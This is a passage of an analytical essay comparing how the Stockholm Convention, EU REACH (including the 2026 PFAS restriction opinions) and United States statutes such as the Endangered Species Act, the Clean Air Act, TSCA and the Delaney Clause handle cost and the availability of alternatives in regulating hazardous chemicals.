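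Like decaBDE, DBDPE is an additive that is mixed into plastic without bonding to it, so it can leak out during a product's use and after its disposal. *Chemical profile DBDPE*, published under Australia's industrial chemicals scheme (IChEMS), reports that the national regulator judged DBDPE to meet the Stockholm screening criteria. The European Union named it a substance of very high concern in 2025 because it is very persistent and accumulates strongly in living things.

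Both Montreal tests exclude harmful substitutes, and Annex F covers the risks of alternatives, but these rules can do little about a chemical with large gaps in its safety data. Manufacturers probably replaced decaBDE with DBDPE because the two chemicals were similar enough to swap without redesigning products. That similarity was also a reason to suspect that DBDPE would behave like decaBDE in the environment.

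A smaller version of this problem arose in the review of the PFOB exemption, when a United States observer asked the committee to remove references to the screening criteria from the part of its plan on alternatives, so that nobody would think it had formally assessed those alternatives. The concern is understandable, because a passing remark in a committee document could damage the market for a chemical that no government has nominated. But checking substitutes against the criteria at this stage might identify another substitute like DBDPE before industry comes to depend on it.

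Another replacement flame retardant, TBPH, is under suspicion alongside DBDPE. The European Union has nominated TBPH, which suppliers marketed as a substitute for certain other brominated flame retardants. Both nominations were on the September 2026 agenda, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC.22)*. The committee's task there was only to screen them, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin explains, so it was still two stages away from considering what would replace DBDPE.

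Some governments have moved ahead of the treaty. The Canadian proposal described by pinfa, a trade association for makers of competing flame retardants, would ban DBDPE after six months but allow permits for three years where no feasible alternative existed. It would allow imports for wire and cable for five years, and replacement parts for 20 years. The car maker Kia objected to the science and asked for a board of review. Canada's environment minister refused, saying in a letter published by the Government of Canada that the objection did not raise enough doubt about the assessment.

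Australia's Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water's *Proposed standard decabromodiphenyl ethane DBDPE* would exempt vehicles, electronics and buildings until July 2033, and replacement parts until as late as July 2048. These long exemptions are one consequence of replacing decaBDE with a bad substitute. Industry has now built two generations of products around brominated flame retardants, and spare parts for the second may contain DBDPE more than thirty years after decaBDE was listed.

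Something similar happened under the Montreal Protocol. Hydrofluorocarbons replaced many ozone-depleting gases in refrigerators and air conditioners, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed to phase them down. The original controls were still worth having, because the ozone layer was in danger and hydrofluorocarbons do not damage it. Whether the decaBDE listing was worth having is harder to judge, because DBDPE shares some of the properties that led governments to ban decaBDE.

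### Testing for alternatives before or after listing

If a treaty could list velorine only once a substitute existed, its manufacturer would have a strong reason not to find one, because success would give governments the evidence they needed to ban its product. The firm also knows more than anyone about what velorine does and why customers buy it, so outsiders would struggle to prove that it had not looked hard enough. Detergent makers would have an incentive to find a substitute, but their customers could still buy cheap velorine and would have little reason to help them run trials.

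Listing a chemical changes the incentives, because the manufacturer then needs a substitute to keep its customers and workshops have to find one before the deadline. Methyl bromide is fairly good evidence that listing can lead to substitutes, though it is a single case and the phase-out took far longer than planned.

Moving the test to the exemption stage does not fully remove the original problem. If an exemption lasts for as long as no alternative exists, its holder again gains by not finding one. The research duty in Decision IX/6 and expiry dates are both meant to prevent this. The Stockholm Convention relies mainly on expiry dates, which the COP can extend.

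The main argument for testing for alternatives before a chemical is listed is that a ban does not guarantee that chemists will find a safe substitute or that drug regulators will approve it in time. The people who lose out may have had no part in the search, such as patients who lose their inhalers or families in malarial areas. Governments could avoid some of these losses by identifying hard-to-replace uses beforehand, but they can easily miss one, as the late discovery of UV-328 in aircraft showed in 2025.

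But that is an argument for collecting information early, not for making a substitute a condition of listing. DDT has been on the Stockholm list from the beginning, and malarial countries have never had to stop using it before they have an alternative. A firm deadline creates more pressure than DDT's open-ended permission, but it does more damage if it is wrong. Deadlines therefore make most sense where the loss would be mainly commercial or where, as with PFOB, replacements are already in trials.

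The committee's members are having this argument about MCCPs. Amit Raj of India wants the coming review to concentrate on adding or extending exemptions, because the chemicals have many uses and research into substitutes is expensive. Alaska Community Action on Toxics wants the review to begin at once, so that companies that have already switched can show others how. Raj's concern about cost is real, particularly for firms in developing countries, but longer exemptions would give those firms less reason to fund the research.

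## Separate committees for risk and socioeconomic analysis under EU REACH

The Stockholm review committee writes both the risk profile and the evaluation of costs and alternatives. The European Union splits this work between two committees at its chemicals agency, ECHA, under REACH, its 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. The Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) deals with danger and exposure, and the Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) deals with costs, benefits and alternatives. In 2026 both committees gave opinions on a proposal to ban more than 10,000 chemicals as a group. They agreed that the EU should act but differed on how many uses to exempt.

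### Identification, authorisation and restriction

REACH controls dangerous chemicals in three ways, and economic considerations enter each at a different point.

A government can propose to identify a chemical as a substance of very high concern. Under Article 57, a chemical qualifies if it causes cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, if it combines persistence and bioaccumulation to a specified degree, or if its probable effects give equivalent cause for concern. Velorine would qualify because it causes cancer, regardless of how many workers are exposed or what a ban would cost. Identification mainly obliges suppliers to disclose the chemical in their products, and it makes the chemical a candidate for authorisation without banning it.

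If the European Commission, the EU's executive, adds velorine to the authorisation list, nobody may use it after a set date without permission. A workshop can get permission by keeping exposure below a safe level, whatever the economic value of the use. If it cannot do that, or if scientists cannot identify a safe level, it has to show that the socioeconomic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. The choice of curve for velorine would therefore also determine which legal test applies. A workshop with good ventilation could get permission on that basis if the curve has a threshold, but it would have to make an economic case if the curve is a straight line, which implies that no level is safe.

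A restriction is the closest of the three to a treaty listing. It can ban the manufacture, sale or use of a chemical for everyone, and it takes effect through an entry in Annex XVII. Article 68 requires an "unacceptable risk" that calls for action across the EU, and the decision must take account of socioeconomic impact, including the availability of alternatives.

The same article lets the Commission propose bans on carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants in consumer products without consulting either committee. Based on the cancer finding, it could stop shops selling velorine to home mechanics this way, but a ban in workshops would have to go through the full procedure.

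### A restriction from dossier to vote

The full procedure has a deadline for most of its steps:

- A national authority that announces a restriction has twelve months to submit a dossier. ECHA can also prepare one at the Commission's request.
- ECHA publishes the dossier and takes comments for six months.
- RAC has nine months from publication to give its opinion.
- SEAC has twelve months from publication. It must first release a draft and allow sixty days for comments.
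- The Commission has three months from receiving SEAC's opinion to draft an amendment to Annex XVII.
- The member states vote on the draft in the REACH Committee. It needs the support of 55 per cent of them, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The European Parliament and the Council then have a chance to object.

Both committees start from the same dossier, which describes the risk and the known alternatives and may include an economic analysis. They work largely in parallel, although SEAC finishes later and takes RAC's conclusions into account. REACH therefore assigns the two tasks to separate bodies without making them separate stages.

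RAC's work goes well beyond toxicology. It evaluated the hazards of the 10,000 chemicals, the volumes in use, emissions, risks, and the likely effectiveness and enforceability of a restriction, according to the National Law Review's *RAC Adopts Opinion on Proposed REACH Restriction Proposal for PFAS* (2026). But it may not weigh these findings against cost. 3E (2026) reports that RAC's chair, Roberto Scazzola, described its approach as purely scientific and said that SEAC can consider factors beyond risk.

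For velorine, RAC could conclude that a ban would avoid twelve cancers and sealed machines would avoid nine, so the ban is more effective. It could not say whether avoiding the other three cases is worth an extra €51 million. SEAC could give a view on that, but it has no mandate to decide that velorine is safer than RAC found.

Neither opinion binds the Commission. If its draft departs from the original proposal or from the committees' opinions, the Commission must attach a detailed explanation. Member states also have more influence over the science than the division of labour suggests, because they nominate the experts from whom ECHA's board appoints both committees.

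### The PFAS proposal

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) repel water, grease and dirt. Manufacturers use them in frying pans, jackets, food packaging, semiconductors and medical devices. Many critics call them "forever chemicals" because they barely break down. In January 2023 the authorities of the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed to restrict almost all of them.

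The proposal covers any substance with at least one carbon atom that is fluorinated in a specified way. *RAC and Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction with Targeted Derogations* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the full definition. The proposal excludes a few subgroups that the proposers consider fully degradable, and firefighting foams have a separate restriction. The Stockholm Convention has listed PFAS one small family at a time, which leaves industry free to switch to a closely related substance, as it did when it replaced decaBDE with DBDPE. A ban on the whole group is meant to prevent this.

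The first consultation drew more than 5,600 comments. In response, the five authorities revised the proposal in June 2025 and added eight sectors to the fourteen they had already examined alongside PFAS manufacturing. They considered a full ban, a ban with exemptions for particular uses (derogations), and continued use under strict emission limits.

RAC based the group approach on the substances' persistence, combined with other properties that vary from one substance to another. It did not find that all 10,000 are toxic. It acknowledged limited evidence of toxicity, mobility and bioaccumulation for fluoropolymers, the plastics used in non-stick coatings and seals, but kept them in the proposal because fluoropolymer factories and waste release other PFAS. Industry wanted fluoropolymers excluded, but SEAC also opposed this. Both committees opposed excluding the supposedly degradable subgroups.

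RAC also agreed with the proposers that nobody can identify a reliably safe level of exposure. It therefore used emissions as a proxy for risk, counting each additional tonne released as additional harm. This makes the options easy to rank but gives little indication of how many people will fall ill.

### Where the committees differ

RAC adopted its final opinion on 2 March 2026, and SEAC agreed its draft eight days later. ECHA announced that both committees supported a restriction "subject to specific derogations". The announcement was accurate, but it made the committees' positions sound closer than they were. The table draws on the comparison in White & Case's *Europe's PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026).

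| Issue | RAC, final opinion | SEAC, draft opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban after 18 months | Best way to limit the risk, with very few exemptions | Does not balance costs and benefits well enough |
| Exemptions for particular industrial uses | Rejects nearly all | Supports many, rejects a few, cannot decide on others |
| Protective equipment | Supports exemptions for 13.5 years | Supports them in whole or in part |
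| Active ingredients in medicines, pesticides and biocides | Accepts an exemption in principle, with controls on emissions | Opposes an exemption without an end date |
| Spare parts | Accepts an exemption, with controls on emissions | Considers the proposed exemption too broad |
| Extra controls on exempt uses | Recommends labels, management plans and reporting | Agrees in principle but cannot say whether they are worth the cost |

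RAC estimated that a full ban would cut emissions by 96 per cent, or about 3.3 million tonnes over thirty years. A ban with the proposed exemptions would cut them by 76 per cent and allow a further 700,000 tonnes of emissions. The exemptions for protective equipment account for about 5,900 of those tonnes, less than 1 per cent. RAC accepted these exemptions on risk grounds, because workers could be hurt without the equipment.

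RAC's preference for a full ban is unsurprising, since almost every exemption adds emissions and the committee cannot consider what a use is worth. Its opinion is good evidence of how much pollution the exemptions would allow, but it cannot show that they are unjustified.

SEAC objected to a full ban because some uses had little prospect of a substitute. It also disagreed with the proposers' practice of granting exemptions solely because no feasible alternative existed. It wanted to know how much each use would emit and what society would lose if the use stopped. Under this approach, a workshop that cleaned costume jewellery with velorine could lose its exemption even if nothing else worked, because the jewellery might not be worth the pollution.

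SEAC is not always the more lenient of the two committees. It opposed a permanent exemption for the active ingredients in medicines and pesticides because, without an assessment of the effects of banning them, it could not tell whether the costs outweighed the benefits. It also questioned claims that certain uses had no alternatives, according to the National Law Review's *Second Public Consultation on PFAS EU Restriction Just Started* (2026). In transport, however, it wanted to widen an exemption for fluoropolymers to cover all PFAS.

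Some of SEAC's rejections are less strict than they look. The committee found several exemptions for refrigerants and other fluorinated gases "not justified" because they conflicted with a separate EU law on those gases. It recommended exemptions that would follow that law instead.

The exemption lengths have a weaker basis. Most exemptions last five or twelve years on top of the 18-month transition. SEAC accepted these periods for practical reasons but noted that the proposers had chosen them rather arbitrarily.

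SEAC also considered exempting professional musicians' strings, which contain a fluorinated plastic. It had no data on the costs but said that the exemption "could be justified", depending on how policymakers value culture. The Montreal parties had made a similar judgement themselves when they included "cultural and intellectual" life in their test for essential uses.

### SEAC's final opinion

The consultation on SEAC's draft opinion ended on 25 May 2026 and drew 3,511 comments from 44 countries, including over 1,000 from Germany and about 600 from Japan (de la Flor Tejero, *ECHA’s update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*, 2026). SEAC adopted its final opinion by consensus on 19 November 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH*, 2026).

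SEAC did not change its main conclusion, which supports banning PFAS as a group, with exemptions for uses where the costs of a ban to society would exceed the benefits. It found the 18-month transition generally appropriate but could not say whether certain uses need longer. It still had too little information to judge the costs and benefits of the additional controls on exempt uses, according to ABC Color's *La agencia química de la UE respalda restringir PFAS a escala europea* (2026).

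SEAC described the exemptions it supports as necessary but not sufficient. It lacked the data to identify others that may be needed to keep the restriction proportionate. The Commission and member states will therefore have to decide on some exemptions without a completed expert evaluation, much as the Stockholm COP did with chlorpyrifos in 2025.

The largest gap is the eight sectors added in 2025, which include printing, seals, machinery, explosives, technical textiles and military applications. Neither committee evaluated them in detail, because ECHA said that doing so would take the work well beyond 2026. According to Enes and Mezzasalma's slides on ECHA's next steps, the opinions still cover more than 90 per cent of PFAS emissions and volumes. SEAC recommends exempting every use in the eight sectors until the sectors have been evaluated.

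Under that recommendation, the uses would continue despite the uncertainty. The alternative would be to ban them first and evaluate them later, which could stop production of seals or medical products that nobody can yet replace. A temporary exemption seems reasonable if the evaluation has a firm deadline, but the wording in SEAC's draft is only "as soon as possible".

Campaigners and industry both appealed to the Commission. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that Amelie Ott of the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, called for exemptions only for essential uses with no alternative. Industry groups want as many exemptions as possible, for products from aircraft to solar panels. The European pharmaceutical federation had warned earlier in the year that companies would move production abroad without clear and lasting exemptions for medicines.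 Companies that want an exemption have an obvious reason to make such threats, but the federation has some reason for concern because SEAC refused to support a permanent one.

### Costs in euros and benefits in tonnes

Critics of socioeconomic analysis often say that costs are easier to count than health benefits. A manufacturer can estimate the cost of a new production line, but it is much harder to estimate how many cancers or fertility problems a tonne of PFAS will cause, especially when it contains dozens of substances and will remain in the environment for generations.

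The PFAS case supports this criticism to some extent. If giving up the exempt uses cost society €70 billion (an invented figure), a full ban would cost €100,000 for each of the additional 700,000 tonnes it kept out of the environment. RAC's figures cannot show whether that is a good price, because they measure emissions, not illness. If SEAC has to compare a cost in euros with a tonnage, it may well give the cost more weight.

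Part of the benefit can be valued in money. Seven EU governments and Norway have cited a Commission report which estimated that stopping PFAS releases at source would save €110 billion by 2040, while treating polluted water would cost more than €1,000 billion. SEAC considered expected clean-up costs when it concluded that the EU should act. But an estimate for all PFAS pollution does not show whether a particular exemption, such as one for aircraft hydraulic fluid, is worth having.

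After the final opinion, SEAC chair Maria Ottati defended the committee's work, saying it had carefully weighed the costs and benefits to society, according to tv3.lt's *„Amžinųjų chemikalų“ yra ir keptuvėse*. Her best evidence is that SEAC supported a very broad ban without a complete monetary estimate of the benefits, so it clearly gave unmeasured benefits some weight. The cost data were also poor for some uses, which is why SEAC could not reach a conclusion on food packaging or on several uses in energy and construction.

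The critics are more concerned with cases where the evidence is uncertain. EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026) urges policymakers to apply the precautionary principle in such cases. SEAC applied something like this principle to medicines and pesticides, where missing evidence counted against a permanent exemption, but in the eight unevaluated sectors it counted in favour of a temporary exemption.

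### Who supplies the economic evidence

A company applying for authorisation to keep using a chemical writes the analysis of alternatives and usually the analysis of costs and benefits, so it could exaggerate how hard switching would be. SEAC reviews the application, and outsiders can submit information about alternatives.

The EU courts have found that the Commission did not always properly check claims that no alternatives existed. In 2016 it authorised the sale of two lead chromate pigments for paint, although Sweden argued that substitutes were already available. In *Sweden v Commission* (2019), the General Court annulled the decision because the Commission had granted the authorisation before properly establishing that there were no alternatives. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in 2021. A court can therefore enforce the test, but the company had already held its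 authorisation for more than two years when the General Court ruled.

Public authorities write the dossier for a restriction, so the bias should be smaller, but they still depend on companies for much of the evidence about costs and alternatives. ECHA counted 161 comments in an earlier consultation on a SEAC draft, for a restriction that affected firefighting foam and photographic coatings, among other uses. Companies sent 93 and trade associations 44, together 85 per cent of the total, while non-governmental organisations sent eight.

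The imbalance does not prove that SEAC was misled. A firm with a product at stake is bound to be more willing to fill in a form than a resident who drinks slightly polluted water. Firms can also correct real mistakes. Their comments on the PFAS proposal helped reveal uses in the eight sectors that the authorities had not examined separately. The Stockholm committee had no such early warning for UV-328.

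Companies also have complaints about the process. The survey on SEAC's draft limited each free-text answer to 5,000 characters and allowed no attachments. It had no specific questions for the eight additional sectors, whose companies could comment only in a general survey. These limits made thousands of replies manageable but made it harder for companies to document their claims and for SEAC to check them.

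### Late decisions and the REACH revision

The PFAS proposal was late long before it reached the Commission. The five authorities announced it in July 2021, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026), and took eighteen months instead of twelve to submit the dossier. The formal consultation opened on 22 March 2023, according to Mondaq's *PFAS In The EU* (2026). RAC's opinion was therefore due in December 2023 and SEAC's in March 2024. RAC was more than two years late and SEAC about two years and eight months. ECHA attributes the delay to the size of the proposal, which is plausible because REACH sets the same deadlines for one chemical as for 10,000.

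The Commission often misses its deadlines too. In 2024 the European Ombudsman found that the Commission took an average of 14.5 months to prepare draft authorisation decisions, although REACH allows only three, and called this maladministration. Restrictions can also take a long time to become law. SEAC supported the restriction on PFAS in firefighting foam in June 2023 (SpecialChem, *ECHA's SEAC Supports Gradual Ban on PFAS in Firefighting Foams*). The Commission adopted the restriction in October 2025 (AIHA, 2026), about 28 months later.

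At that pace, the wider PFAS restriction would become law in early 2029. The Commission's draft is due about three months after ECHA sends it the opinions. White & Case expects adoption in 2027, while Keller and Heckman, the law firm that wrote the National Law Review's article on the second consultation, expects publication in 2029 or 2030. If the restriction is published in 2030, a 13.5-year exemption would last until about 2043.

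The emissions caused by delay can be roughly compared with those allowed by exemptions. On RAC's figures, a full ban would avoid an average of about 110,000 tonnes of emissions a year. The 700,000 tonnes that the exemptions would allow are therefore about what would be emitted if a full ban were delayed by a little over six years. The amount avoided would vary from year to year, but the comparison suggests that a quick restriction with exemptions could prevent more pollution than a full ban that took much longer to negotiate.

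The day before SEAC adopted its opinion, the European Court of Auditors criticised the EU for regulating PFAS too slowly. finanzen.at's *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026) reports that the auditors also found that companies have not registered most of the substances, so the EU knows little about their dangers, and that one member state in three carries out no checks. The audit covered more than REACH restrictions, and Euronews' *EU has failed to curb harmful 'forever chemicals', auditors warn* (2026) adds that the auditors also blamed outdated limits for food and drinking water. Some governments have acted ahead of the EU. France banned PFAS in cosmetics, ski wax and most clothing from January 2026, and Denmark planned a ban on some consumer products from that July.

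In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the Commission promised to revise REACH, but it has repeatedly postponed its proposal. In 2025 its internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board issued a negative opinion on the draft impact assessment, and the Commission made no proposal that year. The PFAS restriction is going ahead under the existing procedure.

One idea for the REACH revision is to allow the most harmful chemicals only for essential uses. The Commission's 2024 criteria for such uses closely follow the Montreal Protocol's test. Ott demands a similar restriction on PFAS, but SEAC applied a different test. A profitable industrial process with very low emissions might pass SEAC's test because banning it would cost more than it gained, yet fail the essential-use test because society could manage without the product.

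## United States statutes that exclude cost from listing and hazard findings

Under REACH, the European Commission weighs danger and cost together. Four United States laws instead forbid an agency to consider cost at one step. Three of them allow the agency to consider cost later, but the Delaney Clause, a rule on food additives, never does.

| Law | Decision that must ignore cost | Where the law admits cost |
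|---|---|---|
| Endangered Species Act | Whether to list a species | Designating habitat, and protecting newly listed threatened species |
| Clean Air Act, national standards | How clean the air must be | State plans for meeting the standard |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | Whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk | The rule that controls the chemical |
| Delaney Clause | Whether an additive that causes cancer may go into food | Nowhere |

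Only the Delaney Clause depends on hazard alone. The other three require an agency to judge risk.

### Listing species and designating their habitat

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects animals and plants at risk of extinction. The Fish and Wildlife Service handles most land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service handles most marine ones. Their joint proposal in the Federal Register (2025) restates the Act's rule that they must base listing decisions "solely" on the best scientific and commercial data available. Commercial data here means figures on trade in the species, such as sales of its skins, not the cost of protecting it.

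In 1982, Congress added the word "solely" to the Endangered Species Act's requirement that listing decisions be based on the best available scientific and commercial data. The Reagan administration had begun putting proposed listings through the economic review it required for new regulations, and listings had slowed sharply. In its report on the amendment, the House committee wrote that economic considerations "have no relevance" to a species' status.

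Until 2019, the agencies' own regulation said that they make listing decisions "without reference to possible economic or other impacts". They deleted the phrase that year, restored it in 2024 and proposed in November 2025 to delete it again, arguing that the Act contains no such words. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Administration Revises Endangered Species Act Regulations to Strengthen Certainty* describes the aim as "transparent consideration of economic impacts". Under the proposal, the agencies could compile cost studies for the public, but cost still could not inform a listing, as Doyle (2025) explains in *Trump admin revives idea of allowing FYI cost studies in ESA listings*. FWS completed two related rules in July 2026, but neither covers this phrase.

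The deletion would change little in law, because "solely" would remain, but it might matter more in practice. An official who has just read that a listing will close a mine may find the evidence of a species' decline less convincing.

Cost is a lawful consideration when the agencies designate critical habitat, broadly the areas a species needs to recover. After designation, federal agencies must ensure that nothing they build, fund or permit is likely to destroy the habitat. Before designating an area, FWS must consider the economic and other impacts. It may exclude the area if doing so brings more benefit than including it, unless the exclusion would cause the species to go extinct.

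One of the July 2026 rules turns part of that discretion into a duty. According to the National Law Review's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026), FWS must now analyse an exclusion whenever a proponent supplies credible information about a meaningful economic impact, and must exclude the area if the benefits of exclusion outweigh those of inclusion. The information triggers the analysis but doesn't decide its result, so Earthjustice's description of the rule as an "effective veto" for industry, in a complaint on behalf of conservation groups, is too strong. But FWS will often have to compare a mine's lost profits with a benefit to wildlife that is hard to price, the same difficulty SEAC had with PFAS.

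The other rule concerns threatened species, those likely to become endangered. FWS used to give most of them the protections of endangered species automatically. For each species it lists as threatened after 20 August 2026, it will instead write a separate rule that takes economic impact into account. The listing decision itself still excludes cost. FWS has no deadline for writing these rules, so a species could be listed for some time before killing it is prohibited.

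### Air quality standards and *Whitman*

The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national standards for common pollutants at levels "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 EPA tightened the standards for ozone and fine particles, and industry groups and several states sued. They wanted EPA to consider the cost of the new limits.

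In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to let EPA consider cost when setting national air quality standards under the Clean Air Act. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the provision refers only to health, while other parts of the Act expressly mention cost, so Congress knew how to include it. He wrote that cost was "full of potential for canceling the conclusions drawn from direct health effects" (text reproduced in the Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*), and that Congress would not have let EPA consider so powerful a factor through modest words such as "requisite".

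The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Upholds EPA Standard-Setting Under the Clean Air Act* also describes industry's argument that cost is itself a health matter. A very strict standard might close whole industries and impoverish their workers, which would harm their health. Scalia accepted that this could happen, but he thought Congress had known this and had mentioned cost in the provisions where it wanted cost considered.

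States can still consider cost when they decide how to meet a standard. A state can require larger emission cuts from a factory that can make them cheaply than from one that cannot.

The ruling left a problem with pollutants that have no safe level. EPA does not set zero standards for those a modern economy cannot avoid producing, so "requisite" has to mean something short of perfect safety. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, wrote that EPA could consider which risks the public ordinarily tolerates, and so avoid standards "ruinous to industry". It is hard to see how an administrator could follow that advice without thinking about cost.

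### *Michigan v. EPA* and the word "appropriate"

Fourteen years later, Scalia reached the opposite result under another part of the same Act. EPA could regulate hazardous pollutants from power plants only if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary" after studying the health hazards. EPA devised a two-stage procedure in which it made that finding without considering cost, then considered cost when it set the emission limits.

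EPA estimated that the limits would cost $9.6 billion a year. The benefits of cutting mercury and the other hazardous pollutants that it could express in dollars were only $4 million to $6 million. But the equipment that cuts these pollutants would also remove fine particles, and Legal Planet's *Mercury Rising* (2015) notes that the benefits were three to nine times the cost when that reduction was included.

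In *Michigan et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency et al* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against EPA by five votes to four. The majority held that "appropriate" naturally includes all the relevant factors, among them cost. It also relied on context, as the Harvard Law Review's *Environmental Law Leading Case* explains. Congress had ordered a separate study of mercury that covered the cost of control technology, and the majority inferred that Congress meant EPA to use it.

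The opinions contain probably the clearest judicial argument about whether an agency can leave cost to the second stage. Scalia compared EPA to someone who decides that buying a Ferrari is appropriate and plans to think about cost later, when choosing the sound system. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, compared EPA to a driver who decides to replace worn brake pads before checking prices because she knows from experience that she can shop around.

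The right comparison depends on how much discretion the agency has at the second stage. If it can still choose a cheap control, or none, an early finding commits it to little. If the finding makes an expensive control unavoidable, postponing consideration of cost is almost the same as never considering it. In 2016, EPA made a new finding that did consider cost and again concluded that regulation was appropriate.

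Neither judgment binds a treaty body, but the contrast between them shows that a general word such as "appropriate" or "warranted" may not keep cost out of a first stage, even if the drafters intend it to.

### The asbestos ban that failed in 1991

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let EPA restrict a chemical that presented an unreasonable risk, but required it to choose the "least burdensome" adequate measures. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA issued a rule to phase out most uses of asbestos. Manufacturers challenged the rule, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

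The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but objected that EPA had compared a ban mainly with doing nothing. They said it should have started with the mildest control and worked up, calculating the costs and benefits of each. EPA expected the rule to save 148 to 202 lives, depending on how it discounted future ones, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The cost per life saved was much higher for some products. Banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost roughly a quarter of a billion dollars, and the court remarked that about twice as many Americans would die from swallowing toothpicks as from those products. It also faulted EPA for neglecting the dangers of substitutes, particularly in brakes.

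An agency will seldom ban a substance if it must first work out the cost of every milder option. The decision left many asbestos uses legal, and Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) describes federal regulation as limited for decades afterwards.

In 2016, Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act to remove the "least burdensome" test and require EPA to evaluate a chemical's risk without considering costs or other factors unrelated to risk. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must regulate the chemical until it no longer presents one. When choosing how to regulate, EPA must consider costs and benefits, as far as practicable, and whether feasible alternatives will be available when a ban takes effect. It can also grant time-limited exemptions, such as for a critical use with no safer substitute.

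Once EPA found that velorine posed an unreasonable risk to workers, it could compare the cost of a ban with the cost of the sealed machines. But it could not choose the machines just because they were cheaper if they left workers at unreasonable risk.

### Asbestos and methylene chloride since 2024

EPA's first rule under the amended Act, finished in March 2024, covered chrysotile, the form of asbestos that the Rotterdam parties cannot agree to list. Cost affected the rule's timetable. Eight American plants still used asbestos diaphragms to make chlorine, which water companies need for disinfection. One producer, Olin, had told EPA in 2022 that a ban would worsen a tight supply of chlorine, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban*. EPA had proposed to give the plants two years, but the final rule gave them at least five, and it allowed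 a company converting three plants up to twelve years for the last one.

The Trump administration told the court in June 2025 that it would reconsider EPA's asbestos rule and expected this to take 30 months, but it dropped the plan within weeks, according to Mondaq's *EPA Withdraws Motion To Hold Asbestos Case In Abeyance*. A year later, EPA's lawyers were defending the ban in court. On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge from industry, unions and health groups because none of the challengers had proved that the rule harmed them. The rule stays in force, but the judges did not decide whether it is lawful, according to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*.

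A ruling two months earlier has made that question harder. On 15 September 2026, another panel of the same court struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers. The rule had banned 40 uses and imposed strict workplace controls on 13 others. The National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* calls the decision a federal court's first substantive reading of the 2016 risk provisions.

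The panel held that EPA had to judge the risk of each use, and could not declare the whole chemical an unreasonable risk and then regulate all its uses. It also criticised EPA for ignoring the protective equipment that workers wear. According to Chemical Processing's *EPA's Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned*, the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, also read the ruling as requiring EPA to consider the economic consequences of restrictions. The statute already requires this at the control stage, so the requirement does not by itself put cost into the risk evaluation.

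The dispute over equipment may matter more. EPA generally uses a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 as its benchmark for workers. If assessors assume that every velorine worker wears a respirator that removes 98 per cent of the vapour, the risk falls from 2 in 1,000 to 4 in 100,000, and EPA may have no grounds to regulate that use. A company cannot raise the cost of a ban at this stage, but it can still argue that workers wear respirators. That is a fair scientific argument if they do, but the company has the same reason to make it if they don't.

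EPA is now considering what the ruling means for its rules on two other solvents. By contrast, the Ninth Circuit sent back the rule on decaBDE because EPA had too little evidence for leaving some routes of exposure uncontrolled, according to the National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Congress may amend the Act again. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (Marrapese, 2026) compares a House draft that would revise many parts of the Act with a Senate draft that mostly concerns new chemicals and largely leaves the evaluation of existing ones unchanged. *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026) discusses the Democratic gains in the November 2026 elections. Those gains probably make a return to something like the "least burdensome" test less likely.

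### The Delaney Clause and Red No. 3

In 1958 Congress provided that no food additive may be considered safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. It extended this rule, named after Representative James Delaney, to colourings in 1960. Under the rule, the cancer finding for velorine would bar its use as a flavouring, even if a lifetime of eating it carried a risk of one in a billion.

The courts have read the clause literally. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the clause for colourings has no exception for trivial dangers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had wanted to allow two cosmetic dyes because the danger was trivial. One of them carried an estimated lifetime risk of at most 1 in 19 billion.

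Red No. 3 is a dye used in sweets and some medicines. In January 2025 FDA withdrew its approval for use in food and in drugs that people swallow, after health and consumer groups petitioned it to. The agency cited two studies in which male rats developed cancer after high doses. It also said that the dye causes these tumours through a hormonal mechanism in rats that does not occur in humans, and that the evidence did not support claims that the dye in food endangers people. FDA banned the dye because the Delaney Clause required it to. Food makers have until January 2027 to remove it, and drug makers until January 2028.

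The Delaney Clause is simple, and nobody can weaken it by adjusting an exposure estimate. But it treats a trivial risk like a serious one, and only a change in the law can create an exception. When FDA proposed to ban saccharin in 1977 because it caused cancer in rats, Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. In 1996, Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause.

### Evidence that cost has an influence anyway

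An agency is unlikely to admit that it considered costs when a statute forbids it, so most of the evidence that agencies do this comes from delays and from patterns across many decisions.

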